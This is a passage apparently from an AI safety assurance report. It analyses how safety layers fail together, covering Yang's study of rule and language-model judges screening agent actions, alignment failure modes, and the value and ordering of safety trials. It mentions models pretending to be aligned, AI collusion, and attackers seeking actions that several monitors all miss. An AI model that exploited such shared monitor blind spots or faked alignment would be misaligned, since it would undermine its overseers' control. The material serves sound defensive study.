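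The error from multiplying miss rates grows as a developer adds layers. Three such layers have a joint miss rate of 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 that multiplication gives. With five layers, the true rate is twelve times the product.

The gap between the actual rate of joint failures and the rate independence predicts is even larger when the hard inputs are rare. In a contrived example by Littlewood and colleagues, a single input accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time, and two versions fail together 0.37% of the time, which is 110 times the product of their failure rates. So a low failure rate is not evidence that versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a population of programs that all handle about 99% of inputs correctly, and in which only 10% of programs fail on even the hardest inputs.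 A developer would need seventeen versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives five.

The same reasoning supplies another breaking point for the invented system. Suppose that all the misses of A, B and C fall within one hard class of attempts, such as those in languages that the layers handle badly, and that the layers fail independently within that class. If the class makes up a share h of all attempts, each layer's miss rate inside it is its ordinary rate divided by h. The joint miss rate is then

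h × (0.10/h) × (0.05/h) × (0.02/h) = 0.0001/h².

The joint miss rate exceeds the limit of 0.001 when h is less than about 32%. If all the misses fall in the hardest tenth of attempts, the rate is 0.01, ten times the limit.

A developer can't use the model to find how large the variance is. Littlewood and colleagues explain that estimating the difficulty of one input would require running many separately developed programs on it, and a new project doesn't have them. The result is also an average over versions that programmers might have written. Two particular versions may do better or worse, and could even fail on entirely different inputs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such software requires. They also consider the subjective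 arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives a more hopeful version of the theory, in which the versions come from different development methods, so an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The joint failure rate becomes the average of θ₁(x) × θ₂(x), which equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and the layers then fail together less often than independence predicts. For example, suppose one layer misses 19% of the first half of attempts and 1% of the second, and the other layer does the reverse. Each layer misses 10% overall, so independence predicts that both will miss 1% of attempts, but they both miss only 0.19%.

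This supports Patil and Eslamimehr's advice to make layers diverse, but the attempts that are difficult for one layer must differ from those that are difficult for the others. Having different people build the layers isn't enough.

### Rules and language-model judges

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a company's database in a single step, so developers check the agent's proposed actions before the computer carries them out, often with several checks in a row. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often such checks miss the same actions.

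The test set contains 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 are labeled "block", including credential leaks and destructive commands. Yang counted misses on those 560. One layer is a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns without an AI model. The other four are general-purpose language models acting as judges: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. A layer can also return "review", which refers the action to a person. Since the study had no human reviewers, Yang scored the results twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a miss.

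If "review" counts as a catch, the rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, about 8 actions would get past both, and 7 did. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 actions, so about 6 would get past both if their misses were independent, but 29 did. Haiku missed about half of the actions that Opus missed, compared with about a tenth of all actions.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each result into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate observed:

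multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052, which gives 1.32. The two judges together are worth about one and a third independent layers. The rules and Opus come to 2.06.

If every attempt that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one, the joint miss rate equals the better layer's own miss rate. The scale starts at the resulting value, which Yang calls the floor. The floor is 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates, and it is 1.26 for A and C in the invented system. A reading of 1.26 for that pair would look like a small benefit from A, but it would mean that A stopped nothing that C missed.

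The table lists all ten pairs, counting "review" as a miss. Each expected number is the product of the pair's two separate miss rates, multiplied by 560.

| Pair | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 15 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 12 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 7 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
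| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 11 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 8 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 11 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 15 | 2.03 | 1.09 |

The difference is larger for the whole panel. If the four judges were independent, all of them would miss the same action about once in 3,600 actions. They all missed 19 of the 560 actions, so together they protected only as well as 1.65 independent layers would. With the rules added, only 2 of the 560 actions got through.

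Using judges from different companies helped little, if at all. The pairs that include GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the all-Anthropic pairs, but GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the prompt or the exact model version. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek and kept full records. It reached 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers when paired with the other judges, about the same as two Anthropic models, and 1.83 when paired with the rules. Eslamimehr lists shared base models among the reasons why layers fail together, but on this evidence a developer shouldn't expect much from buying the second judge from another vendor.

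A layer's own score was also a poor guide to its value in the stack. Yang added various layers to each of the four possible trios of judges and counted the actions that the new layer caught after the trio had missed them. Across the four trios, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86 because every trio already caught the actions that the pack newly caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions by itself, still caught 9 that the trios had missed.

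Yang couldn't establish why the judges' misses overlap. Variation in difficulty, the cause in Eckhardt and Lee's model, accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and scored "review". The rest might come from a weakness that language models share, but the data don't show one. Disguised commands got past two judges at once less often than plain ones did, even though disguise was an obvious candidate for a shared weakness.

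### How far to trust the agent study

The finding about judges is much stronger than the finding about rules. All six pairs of judges showed a statistically significant correlation, ranging from 0.33 to 0.60 when "review" is counted as a miss. Alotaibi and colleagues found a similar range in a stack of seven safeguards against harmful prompts. Correlations between the rules and a judge ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was significant.

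Failing to detect a correlation does not show that there is none, so Yang ran an equivalence test. A pair of layers would pass if a miss by one changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed, but three had so few joint misses that they would have failed even if the data had shown no association. The test therefore leaves open whether the rules and the judges are independent.

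Yang also had an advantage that many developers won't have, because the rule layer had already been fitted to much of the test set. Its developers had tuned the rules on 300 of the actions and added rules after seeing misses among another 630. The layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these groups, but 52.9% in the remaining group, which covers areas such as cloud identity and databases. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two layers fail completely independently.

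Every layer missed most of the risky code snippets collected by another team. On these snippets, the rule-and-judge pairs were slightly less than halfway from their floors to full independence, and the pairs of judges were less than a fifth of the way.

No opponent adapted to the layers during the study, and Yang warns readers not to treat a score near 2 as protection against an attacker who looks for actions both layers miss.

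Five of the conclusions depend on whether a "review" answer counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those answers count as catches, which makes it by far the best judge, and 9.8% if they don't, which makes it an ordinary one. The right score depends on whether a person will read the referral and stop the action in time. That is the composition assumption about alarms, and a developer who hasn't tested it should use the 9.8% figure.

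Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Anthropic judges, and some miss rates changed a great deal. An older version of Sonnet missed 21 actions, compared with 95 for the newer one. The judges' misses still overlapped heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rules' misses. A developer with different models probably can't use Yang's miss rates, but has some reason to expect the same pattern of overlap.

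### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Alignment training is harder to study this way than rules and judges are, because some of the feared failures involve models more capable than today's. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore compare techniques by argument. They take seven techniques and seven failure modes, and ask which techniques each failure mode would threaten. A failure mode here is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

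Three of the techniques overlap almost completely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. A variant uses ratings from an AI system, and in weak-to-strong generalization a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under five of the seven conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
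- Models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- Narrow training on a bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The two techniques that use AI supervision could also both fail if AI systems collude. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap in how techniques fail to a shared training process, in which developers first train a model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour.

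Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal patterns associated with concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, although both depend on how training carries over to new situations. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

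Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual. They ran no trials, and they describe their conclusions as exploratory and uncertain. If two techniques share a failure mode, one condition could threaten both. But the comparison doesn't show how often that condition arises or whether both techniques would then fail on the same occasion, so it can't be used to calculate a correlation. It also gives very different conditions equal weight. A reviewer can still use it to question a safety case that counts human feedback and AI feedback as two layers. Under the chemical industry's rule, they would count as one until the developer had shown that they were independent.

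### Which pairs to test first

Before running any trials, a team should be most suspicious of pairs of layers that work by the same mechanism. Two language-model judges are the clearest case, even if they come from different companies. Pairs built on the same model are at least as suspect, since they share both the mechanism and that model's particular weaknesses. The team should also look for classes of attempts that are hard for otherwise dissimilar layers, because Eckhardt and Lee's result doesn't require a shared component. Candidates include attempts in unfamiliar languages and in areas the rules' developers didn't have in mind.

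The choice of trial depends on how much an assumption affects the safety claim, as well as how doubtful it is. Suppose that A and B are both judges and C is a set of rules that fails independently of them. If the correlation between A and B is 0.43, the median Yang found between judges, they would together miss 3.3% of attempts instead of 0.5%. The system's joint miss rate would be about 0.0007, and the safety claim would still hold. If B and C are the two judges instead, the same correlation gives a joint miss rate of 0.0014, and the claim fails. Even 0.33, the lowest correlation between any two judges in the table, gives 0.0011. Yang's layers had higher miss rates than B and C, so these correlations may not carry over exactly, but they are high enough to put a trial of B and C at the top of the list if both are judges.

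This order applies to filters. In a monitoring chain, overlapping failures are an advantage, because steps that fail on the same cases miss fewer cases in total than steps that fail on different ones.

To measure overlap, the team has to run both layers on the same attempts and record both results for each attempt, because separate totals don't show how many misses coincide. If B and C are independent, a thousand harmful attempts should produce about one joint miss. At the correlation that breaks the safety claim, they should produce about ten.

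## When is a trial worth its cost?

A trial is worth running if its value of information exceeds its cost, measured in the same units. The value of information is how much better the decision-maker can expect the decision to turn out if they see the result before deciding. If a team would make the same decision whatever the result, running layers B and C on a thousand harmful attempts would waste money, even though it would show the team a good deal about how often the two layers fail together.

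### The price of a clairvoyant

Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984) that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, since that also depends on the consequences. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee, and asked how high a fee is worth paying.

Let s be the true state of the world, a an action, and u(a, s) the value of the outcome. E stands for an average weighted by probability, and maxₐ means "for the best choice of action". Someone who has to act without further information can expect at best maxₐ E[u(a, s)]. A clairvoyant who reveals s makes it possible to choose the best action for each state:

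value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

The two terms differ only in whether the choice comes after the truth is out or before it. If the clairvoyant reveals only whether one assumption, x, is true, the rest stays uncertain when the decision-maker acts:

value of perfect information about x = Eₓ[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | x)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

The vertical bar means "given". A real trial produces a result, r, such as a pass or a fail, which is evidence about the truth but may be misleading:

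value of a trial = Eᵣ[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | r)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

None of these values can be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore what the clairvoyant or the trial reveals. Perfect information about an assumption is worth at least as much as any trial of that assumption alone, so its value gives a quick upper limit on what to spend on such a trial, before anyone has designed one.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility from the highest price a person should pay for the information. The two can differ when attitudes to risk matter. The example below avoids this complication by assuming that the payoffs already reflect how much the decision-maker cares about each outcome.

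### A deployment decision

Suppose a developer has to decide, based on a layered safety argument, whether to deploy a system. Deploying is worth +10 if the argument holds and −100 if it fails, and holding back is worth 0. The −100 is an average, since a system may run for some time without causing harm even if its safety argument fails.

The team has three doubts about the argument. It puts the probability that the layers fail together too often at 10%, the probability that harmful attempts can bypass a layer at 4%, and the probability that people respond too slowly to alarms at 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that at most one of these faults is present. The argument then fails with probability 15%, and deploying has an expected value of

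0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

Without trials, the best choice is to hold back. Deploying is better only when the probability of a fault is below 10/110, or about 9.1%.

With perfect information, the developer could deploy in exactly the 85% of cases where the argument holds, which is worth 8.5. No programme of trials can be worth more than that to a developer who simply holds back whenever a trial finds a fault.

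A perfect trial of independence finds a fault 10% of the time, and the developer then holds back. Otherwise the developer can deploy with only the bypass and response faults still possible, so the trial is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.5. A perfect trial of bypass is worth nothing by itself, because the developer holds back whatever the result. Even if the system passes, the risk of the other two faults gives deployment a negative expected value (8.5 − 11 = −2.5).

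| Perfect trials run | Chance that the system passes | Chance of a fault after a pass | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 99% | 14.1% | 0 |
| Bypass | 96% | 11.5% | 0 |
| Bypass and response | 95% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Independence | 90% | 5.6% | 3.5 |
| Independence and response | 89% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| Independence and bypass | 86% | 1.2% | 7.5 |
| All three | 85% | 0% | 8.5 |

Two trials can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Trials of independence and bypass are worth 3.5 and 0 separately, but 7.5 together. Once the system has passed the independence trial, the developer will deploy unless it finds a problem elsewhere, so a bypass trial can now prevent a bad deployment. It does so 4% of the time and saves 100 each time, which adds 4 to the independence trial's 3.5.

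Howard found the same effect in a problem about bidding for a contract. A company knows only that its costs will be between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid between 0 and 2. Knowing the costs would add 1/96 to its expected profit, knowing the rival bid 27/96, and knowing both 29/96. The amount of uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to what information is worth. The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as that of the costs, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract.

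A team has to value sets of candidate trials, not just each trial alone. If it dropped every trial worth nothing on its own, it would drop the bypass trial and lose more than half of the available value. Three candidates make seven possible sets, and ten make 1,023.

The table also assumes that the developer shelves the system after a failed trial, but most developers would try to repair it. If a repair cost 4 and always worked, finding the independence fault would lead to a deployment worth 6 instead of nothing. The independence trial would then be worth 4.1, and the bypass trial would be worth 0.24 by itself. These figures are somewhat high because the example allows only one fault at a time, so repairing it makes the system sound. In practice, one fault may be a sign of others.

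### How power changes the value

Real trials miss things. The power of a trial is the probability that it finds a fault if the fault exists. Suppose that a single trial covers all three faults, has the same power, w, against each, and never reports a fault that isn't there. The developer deploys after a pass if that has a positive expected value, so

value of the trial = 8.5 − 15 × (1 − w), or zero if this is negative.

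The 15 is the expected loss from faults if the trial catches none of them. At 80% power, the trial misses a fifth of the faults, so the expected loss is 3 and the trial is worth 8.5 − 3 = 5.5. The value falls to zero at about 43% power. Below that level, at 40% for example, the developer would hold back even after a pass, so the result can't change the decision and the trial has no value.

Narrow trials need more power because passing one leaves the other doubts unresolved. A trial that tests only independence is worth 3.5 if it is perfect, 1.5 at 80% power, and nothing below 65%.

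Larger stakes also require more power. If the loss from a failed argument were 1,000 instead of 100, the trial covering all three faults would be worthless below about 94% power. Perfect trials of independence and bypass together would be worthless too, because they would leave a 1% doubt about response. That doubt seemed safe to leave alone at the lower stakes, but it would now carry an expected loss of 10, which exceeds the expected gain of 8.5 from deploying.

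False alarms do less harm than misses in this example. If the trial with 80% power also failed a sound system 10% of the time, its value would drop from 5.5 to 4.65.

### What a pass is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after a pass:

P(fault | pass) = P(pass | fault) × P(fault) / P(pass).

With 80% power, a system with a fault passes the trial 20% of the time and a sound one always passes. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 15% to 0.2 × 0.15 / (0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15), or 3.4%.

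The rule is easier to use with odds. The same formula gives the probability that the argument holds after a pass, and dividing one by the other removes P(pass). If f is the false alarm rate, this leaves

odds that the argument holds after a pass = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − w).

The last factor measures how strong the evidence from a pass is. The developer starts with odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, that the system is sound, and needs 10 to 1 to deploy. A pass at 80% power with no false alarms multiplies the odds by five, to about 28 to 1. At 43% power it multiplies them by 1.76, which is just enough. If a trial is as likely to fail a sound system as a faulty one, the factor is 1 and a pass provides no evidence.

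A trial's length and number of attempts matter only if they raise its power, because neither appears in the formula. If a red team attacks a system for a month and finds nothing, but its methods could never have revealed a shared weakness in B and C, the result is no reason to think the two layers are independent.

In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false. A trial with high power against a given fault is therefore a severe test of the claim that the fault is absent. Mayo does not assign probabilities to the claims themselves, which helps when reviewers disagree about how likely a fault was to begin with, because they may still agree that a trial would have caught it.

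Severity isn't enough to decide which trial to run. The perfect bypass trial is as severe as a test can be, but it is worth nothing by itself. A trial that covered all three faults with 50% power would be a mild test, yet it would be worth 1. Power also depends on the size of the fault. A trial may easily expose two layers that miss the same attempts half the time, but have almost no chance of exposing a common cause that affects one attempt in a thousand.

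Bloomfield and Rushby similarly ask reviewers to consider how much a result adds to the prior belief in a claim, and whether it would also support the opposite claim. They separate what a test measured from the useful conclusion someone draws from it. For example, the red team may have found no attempt that got past both B and C, but we can conclude that B and C fail independently only if the team had a good chance of finding such attempts.

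They also judge that random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks, which treat a model as a black box, provide very low confidence. If this is right, many trials AI developers can run today may have too little power to justify a high-stakes deployment.

### Barrett and colleagues' ranking of defeaters

Few teams will calculate the value of every set of trials. Barrett and colleagues propose a quicker, three-step method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. In the framework they follow, a defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported until the team has refuted it, accepted it as a residual doubt, or changed the system or the argument to deal with it. All defeaters need attention eventually, but investigating them in a good order can reveal a fatal problem sooner.

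1. Begin with defeaters that threaten the argument's logical soundness by challenging a step in the reasoning.
2. Next, take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be right. Such changes can invalidate earlier analysis, so late discovery wastes work.
3. Give each remaining defeater a score and start with the highest.

The score is

(W₁ × probability + W₂ × impact) / (W₃ × effort).

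Probability is the team's estimate of how likely the defeater is to stand. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is a subjective rating, from 0 to 1, of the work needed to settle whether the defeater stands. The team sets the three weights, W₁ to W₃, in advance.

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to the claim in their cyberattack case about detection and shutdown within seven days. One defeater is that earlier novel attacks, carried out without AI, went undetected for many weeks. The other is that staff have failed to follow a shutdown protocol because of pressure to keep the system online. Neither defeater challenges a reasoning step or requires a particularly wide change, so the choice depends on the scores. All the inputs are hypothetical, and each weight is 1.

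| | Slow detection | Shutdown not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the defeater stands | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in the claim if refuted (17% before) | 25% | 20% |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate slow detection first. It is the more probable defeater, refuting it would raise confidence more, and it takes less effort to settle, so any sensible formula would rank it first.

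The formula is less reliable in harder cases because it adds impact to probability. Slow detection would still score 1.25 even if refuting it didn't raise confidence at all. Barrett and colleagues point out that the impacts in their example are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and they advise the team to check how different weights change the result. Multiplying impact by probability would be closer to the full calculation, where resolving a doubt has no value if it can't affect the conclusion, however probable the doubt is.

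The score also omits the payoffs of the decision. In the example, refuting a defeater raises confidence to 25% at most. If the developer needed about 91%, as in the deployment case, neither investigation alone could lead to a deployment. But Barrett and colleagues also have in mind systems that are already running and will stay online by default. For these systems, a defeater that isn't refuted may be a reason to go offline, so it makes sense to investigate the most probable defeater first.

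In the deployment case, a pass in a perfect independence trial would raise confidence in the argument from 85% to 94.4%, so with an effort of 1 the independence fault scores 0.10 + 0.094, or about 0.19. Bypass scores 0.075 and response 0.019. This order matches the full calculation, except that bypass and response get positive scores although a trial of either alone is worth nothing. If the bypass trial took only a fifth of the effort, its score would rise to 0.38, putting it first. Starting with it might be reasonable for a team that intends to run both trials, but a team that has the resources for only one would waste them on bypass.

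The logical step in the method also does little to rank the composition assumptions. They all support the inference from the layers' individual miss rates to the joint miss rate, so they would all get top priority. The step on wide changes is more useful. A developer can probably close a bypass by routing one internal tool through layer B, but may have to rebuild two layers that share a weakness.

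Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their score works only for independent defeaters. One defeater may make another more likely, a single evaluation may settle two of them, or several may need to be assessed together. The full calculation can handle these cases, but the team has to supply more probabilities. A reasonable compromise is to use the scores to choose four or five candidates and then calculate the value of every combination of them, which is only 15 sets for four candidates.

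### When the probabilities are guesses

The most obvious objection is that the team invented the 10%, 4% and 1% figures. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby would use such probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and would treat their absolute values with caution. They probably wouldn't consider a powerful AI model a less critical system.

However, the decision may not need precise figures. If the other doubts stay at 4% and 1%, a perfect independence trial is worth at least 1 for any doubt about independence between 1% and 35%. Its value peaks at about 4.1, when that doubt is also about 4.1%. The value falls below that level of doubt because the developer would deploy without the trial, and the trial is less likely to find a fault. It falls above that level because the developer would hold back without the trial, and the system is less likely to pass. Two reviewers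 who put the doubt at 5% and 30% should therefore both want to run the trial if it costs 1.

The value of the same trial is much more sensitive to doubt about bypass. If that doubt were above about 7.2% instead of 4%, the developer would hold back even after the system passed the independence trial, so the trial would be worth nothing by itself. A team that isn't sure which side of 7.2% it is on should consider testing independence and bypass together. At 8%, for example, the pair would be worth 7.1. Working out such break-even points shows a team which of its guesses deserve more thought.

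Estimates from outside the team can help. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasoning and revise their figures. Barrett and colleagues replace the experts with language models so that another group can reproduce the estimates and inspect the reasoning. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Yang found that language-model judges from different companies tend to miss the same dangerous actions, and a panel of models might share errors about probabilities too. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training and interests.

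### Faults nobody has listed

A harder objection is that the calculation covers only the faults someone thought of. If there is a probability v of a further fault that no trial on the list can detect, the chance that the argument holds falls from 85% to 85% minus v. Each percentage point of v lowers the value of deploying by 1.1, because the expected benefit falls by 0.1 and the expected loss rises by 1.

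Perfect trials of independence and bypass together are now worth 7.5 − 110v, where v is the chance of an unlisted fault. This value reaches zero when v is about 6.8%. The limit is 3.2% for the independence trial alone and 7.7% for perfect trials of all three listed faults. If a team thinks v is above 7.7%, it should look for unlisted faults instead, because no result from the listed trials would justify deploying.

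Nobody can measure v. The calculation only replaces the vague worry that something may be missing with a question reviewers can argue about, such as whether the chance is below 7%. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the failures in aviation have come from requirements that overlooked a hazard, so a team shouldn't assume that v is small.

Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard than expected value. They want an argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its reviewers cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgment. This standard still depends on what the reviewers can conceive, and a finished case may still contain doubts accepted as residual risks. Value of information is most useful for deciding which doubts to leave as residual risks.

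### Developers who want a pass

The calculation also assumes that the person choosing the trial wants to know the answer. Suppose a manager gains from a release and others bear the loss if it goes wrong. The system would pass a perfect trial of all three faults 85% of the time, and a trial with 10% power 98.5% of the time. The manager will prefer the weak trial, especially if it is cheaper. A developer who would bear most of the loss has no such incentive, since it would be exposed to any faults the trial missed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance, so people who sincerely expect the system to pass can also choose weak trials.

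Outside reviewers can avoid reading too much into a pass by asking about the trial's power, its chance of detecting a fault that exists, before they look at the result. Passing a trial with 10% power lowers the probability of a fault only from 15% to 13.7%, still well above the 9.1% at which deploying breaks even. To estimate the power, someone outside the team could plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the trial finds. The estimate would probably be too high, because the faults people think to plant are likely to be easier to find than those they have overlooked.

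Reviewers also need to know how many trials the developer ran. If a developer can run the trial with 80% power four times and report only a pass, a system with a fault has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of passing at least once, assuming the runs are independent. The reported pass then multiplies the odds by 1.7 instead of five, which brings them to 9.6 to 1, just short of the 10 to 1 needed to deploy. Four passes out of four would be very strong evidence if the runs were independent, but a trial that misses a fault once will often miss it again for the same reason.

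A developer can deal with selective reporting by registering each trial with an outside body before running it and publishing every result. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside reviewers, who would be most useful before the trial begins, when they can still insist on enough statistical power and agree with the developer on which result would stop the deployment.

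## Should cheap trials always come first?

Once a team has decided which trials are worth running, the order should depend on both each trial's cost and how likely it is to refute the safety argument. Running a cheap trial first saves the cost of all the others only if it refutes the argument.

### Peirce's economy of research

In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), the American philosopher C. S. Peirce treated the choice of what to test as a problem of economy. He observed that disproving one hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, and that in physics the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite. He recommended starting with the simplest hypotheses, partly because their consequences are the easiest to work out and compare with observation, and wrote that "if they are wrong, they can be eliminated at less expense than any others". In *Lowell Lecture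 VIII* (1903), he said the leading consideration in choosing which hypotheses to try is economy of money, time, thought and energy.

*Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, by Nyrup, develops Peirce's idea into mathematical models of which hypotheses are worth pursuing, and separates that question from which ones to accept. A safety team needs to separate them too, because it may have good reason to test an assumption early even if it has no particular reason to think the assumption false.

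Peirce had another reason for starting with simple hypotheses. He thought people have an instinct for guessing correctly about mechanical forces and how minds work, so in those subjects the simplest hypothesis is likely to be right. He was looking for a hypothesis that would survive every test, so it made sense to try the likely ones early. A safety team already has the claim it wants to make and needs to find out quickly if it is wrong, so it should favour trials that are likely to refute the claim, as well as trials that are cheap.

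### The least-cost order

Industrial engineers met this problem in factory inspections. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, describe an item that has to pass several tests, each with its own cost and its own chance of a pass. The inspection ends as soon as the item fails one. L. G. Mitten published a solution in 1960. If the results are independent and testing stops at the first refutation, the average cost is lowest when the team runs the trials in rising order of

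cost of the trial / probability that it refutes the argument.

The proof only requires comparing two neighbouring trials. Let their costs be c₁ and c₂ and their probabilities of refutation r₁ and r₂, and let S be the probability that the system passes every trial before them. Each trial's cost counts in proportion to the chance that testing is still going on, which is also how Black (1965) calculates the cost of searching for a hidden target. The two possible orders cost

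- trial 1 first: S × [c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂]
- trial 2 first: S × [c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁]

The first cost minus the second is S × (r₂c₁ − r₁c₂), which is negative when c₁/r₁ is less than c₂/r₂. The swap doesn't affect any other trial, because earlier trials have already run and later ones run only if the system passes both, which is equally likely in either order. So whenever a trial comes directly before one with a lower ratio, swapping them saves money. Repeating these swaps eventually puts the ratios in rising order, and no other order can be cheaper.

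Suppose a team is choosing among four trials. It can replay logged attempts through the current layers, have a red team attack the whole system, stage a false incident to see how people respond to the alarm, or audit the system for routes that bypass a layer. The figures for effort, in person-weeks, and the probabilities are invented.

| Trial | Cost | Chance of refutation | Cost divided by chance |
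|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged attempts | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| End-to-end red team | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| Alarm drill | 4 | 10% | 40 |
| Bypass audit | 2 | 4% | 50 |

The table lists the trials in the order the rule gives. On average, this order costs

1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.405 × 2 = 12.61.

The multipliers are the chances that the team still needs the next trial. If the team instead starts with the cheapest trial and works up to the most expensive, the average cost is

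1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.864 × 4 + 0.7776 × 10 = 14.03.

Starting with the trials most likely to refute the argument would cost 13.11, and the worst possible order would cost 14.91. Running the cheapest trials first therefore gives up more than half of what a good order can save. Nearly all the loss comes from leaving the red team until last. It is by far the most expensive trial, but half the time it makes the remaining ones unnecessary.

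The difference matters more if the team might run out of money. With 11 person-weeks, it could run the replay and the red team, which together have a 55% chance of refuting the argument. The three trials that take the least work have only a 22% chance together, and running them would leave 4 person-weeks, too few for the red team.

The estimates don't have to be very good. The red team stays second as long as its chance of refutation is above 25%. Whether the drill or the audit comes third hardly matters, because it changes the average effort by only about 0.02 person-weeks. The system passes all four trials 39% of the time, in which case they take the full 17 person-weeks in any order.

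### Trials that find the same faults

Two trials may find the same faults, just as two layers may depend on the same thing. A red team would probably begin with known attacks, so suppose it would find every fault that the replay can find. The replay takes 1 person-week and has a 10% chance of finding a fault, which would save the red team's 10 person-weeks. Running the replay first therefore takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 person-weeks, the same as skipping it.

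If the replay took 1.5 person-weeks instead, its ratio would be 15, and the rule would still put it ahead of the red team. But skipping the replay would save half a person-week on average. When a larger trial covers everything that a smaller one does, the smaller one is worth running only if it takes fewer person-weeks than its chance of refutation multiplied by the person-weeks the larger trial takes.

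Overlap can also change the order of the remaining trials. The replay and the drill would both expose a monitor that fails to raise an alert. If passing the replay cut the drill's chance of refutation from 10% to 3%, the drill's ratio would rise to 133, so the audit should run before the drill. A team can allow for this by recalculating the ratios after each trial the argument passes.

Some dependence between trial results doesn't change the order. If at most one fault can be present, as in the deployment example, finding one rules out the others, so the results are not independent, but the swapping argument still works. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports a matching result for engineers who know that a single component made a system fail and want to find which one.

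### Trials that need other trials first

Sometimes a trial with a poor ratio has to come early because a better one depends on it. Suppose the red team can't start until the audit has mapped the routes into the system. The two trials then form a block that costs 2 + 0.96 × 10 = 11.6 on average and refutes the argument 52% of the time, so its ratio is about 22. That puts the block after the replay and before the drill. The audit, which has the worst ratio of the four, moves from last place to second, and the average cost rises to 13.17.

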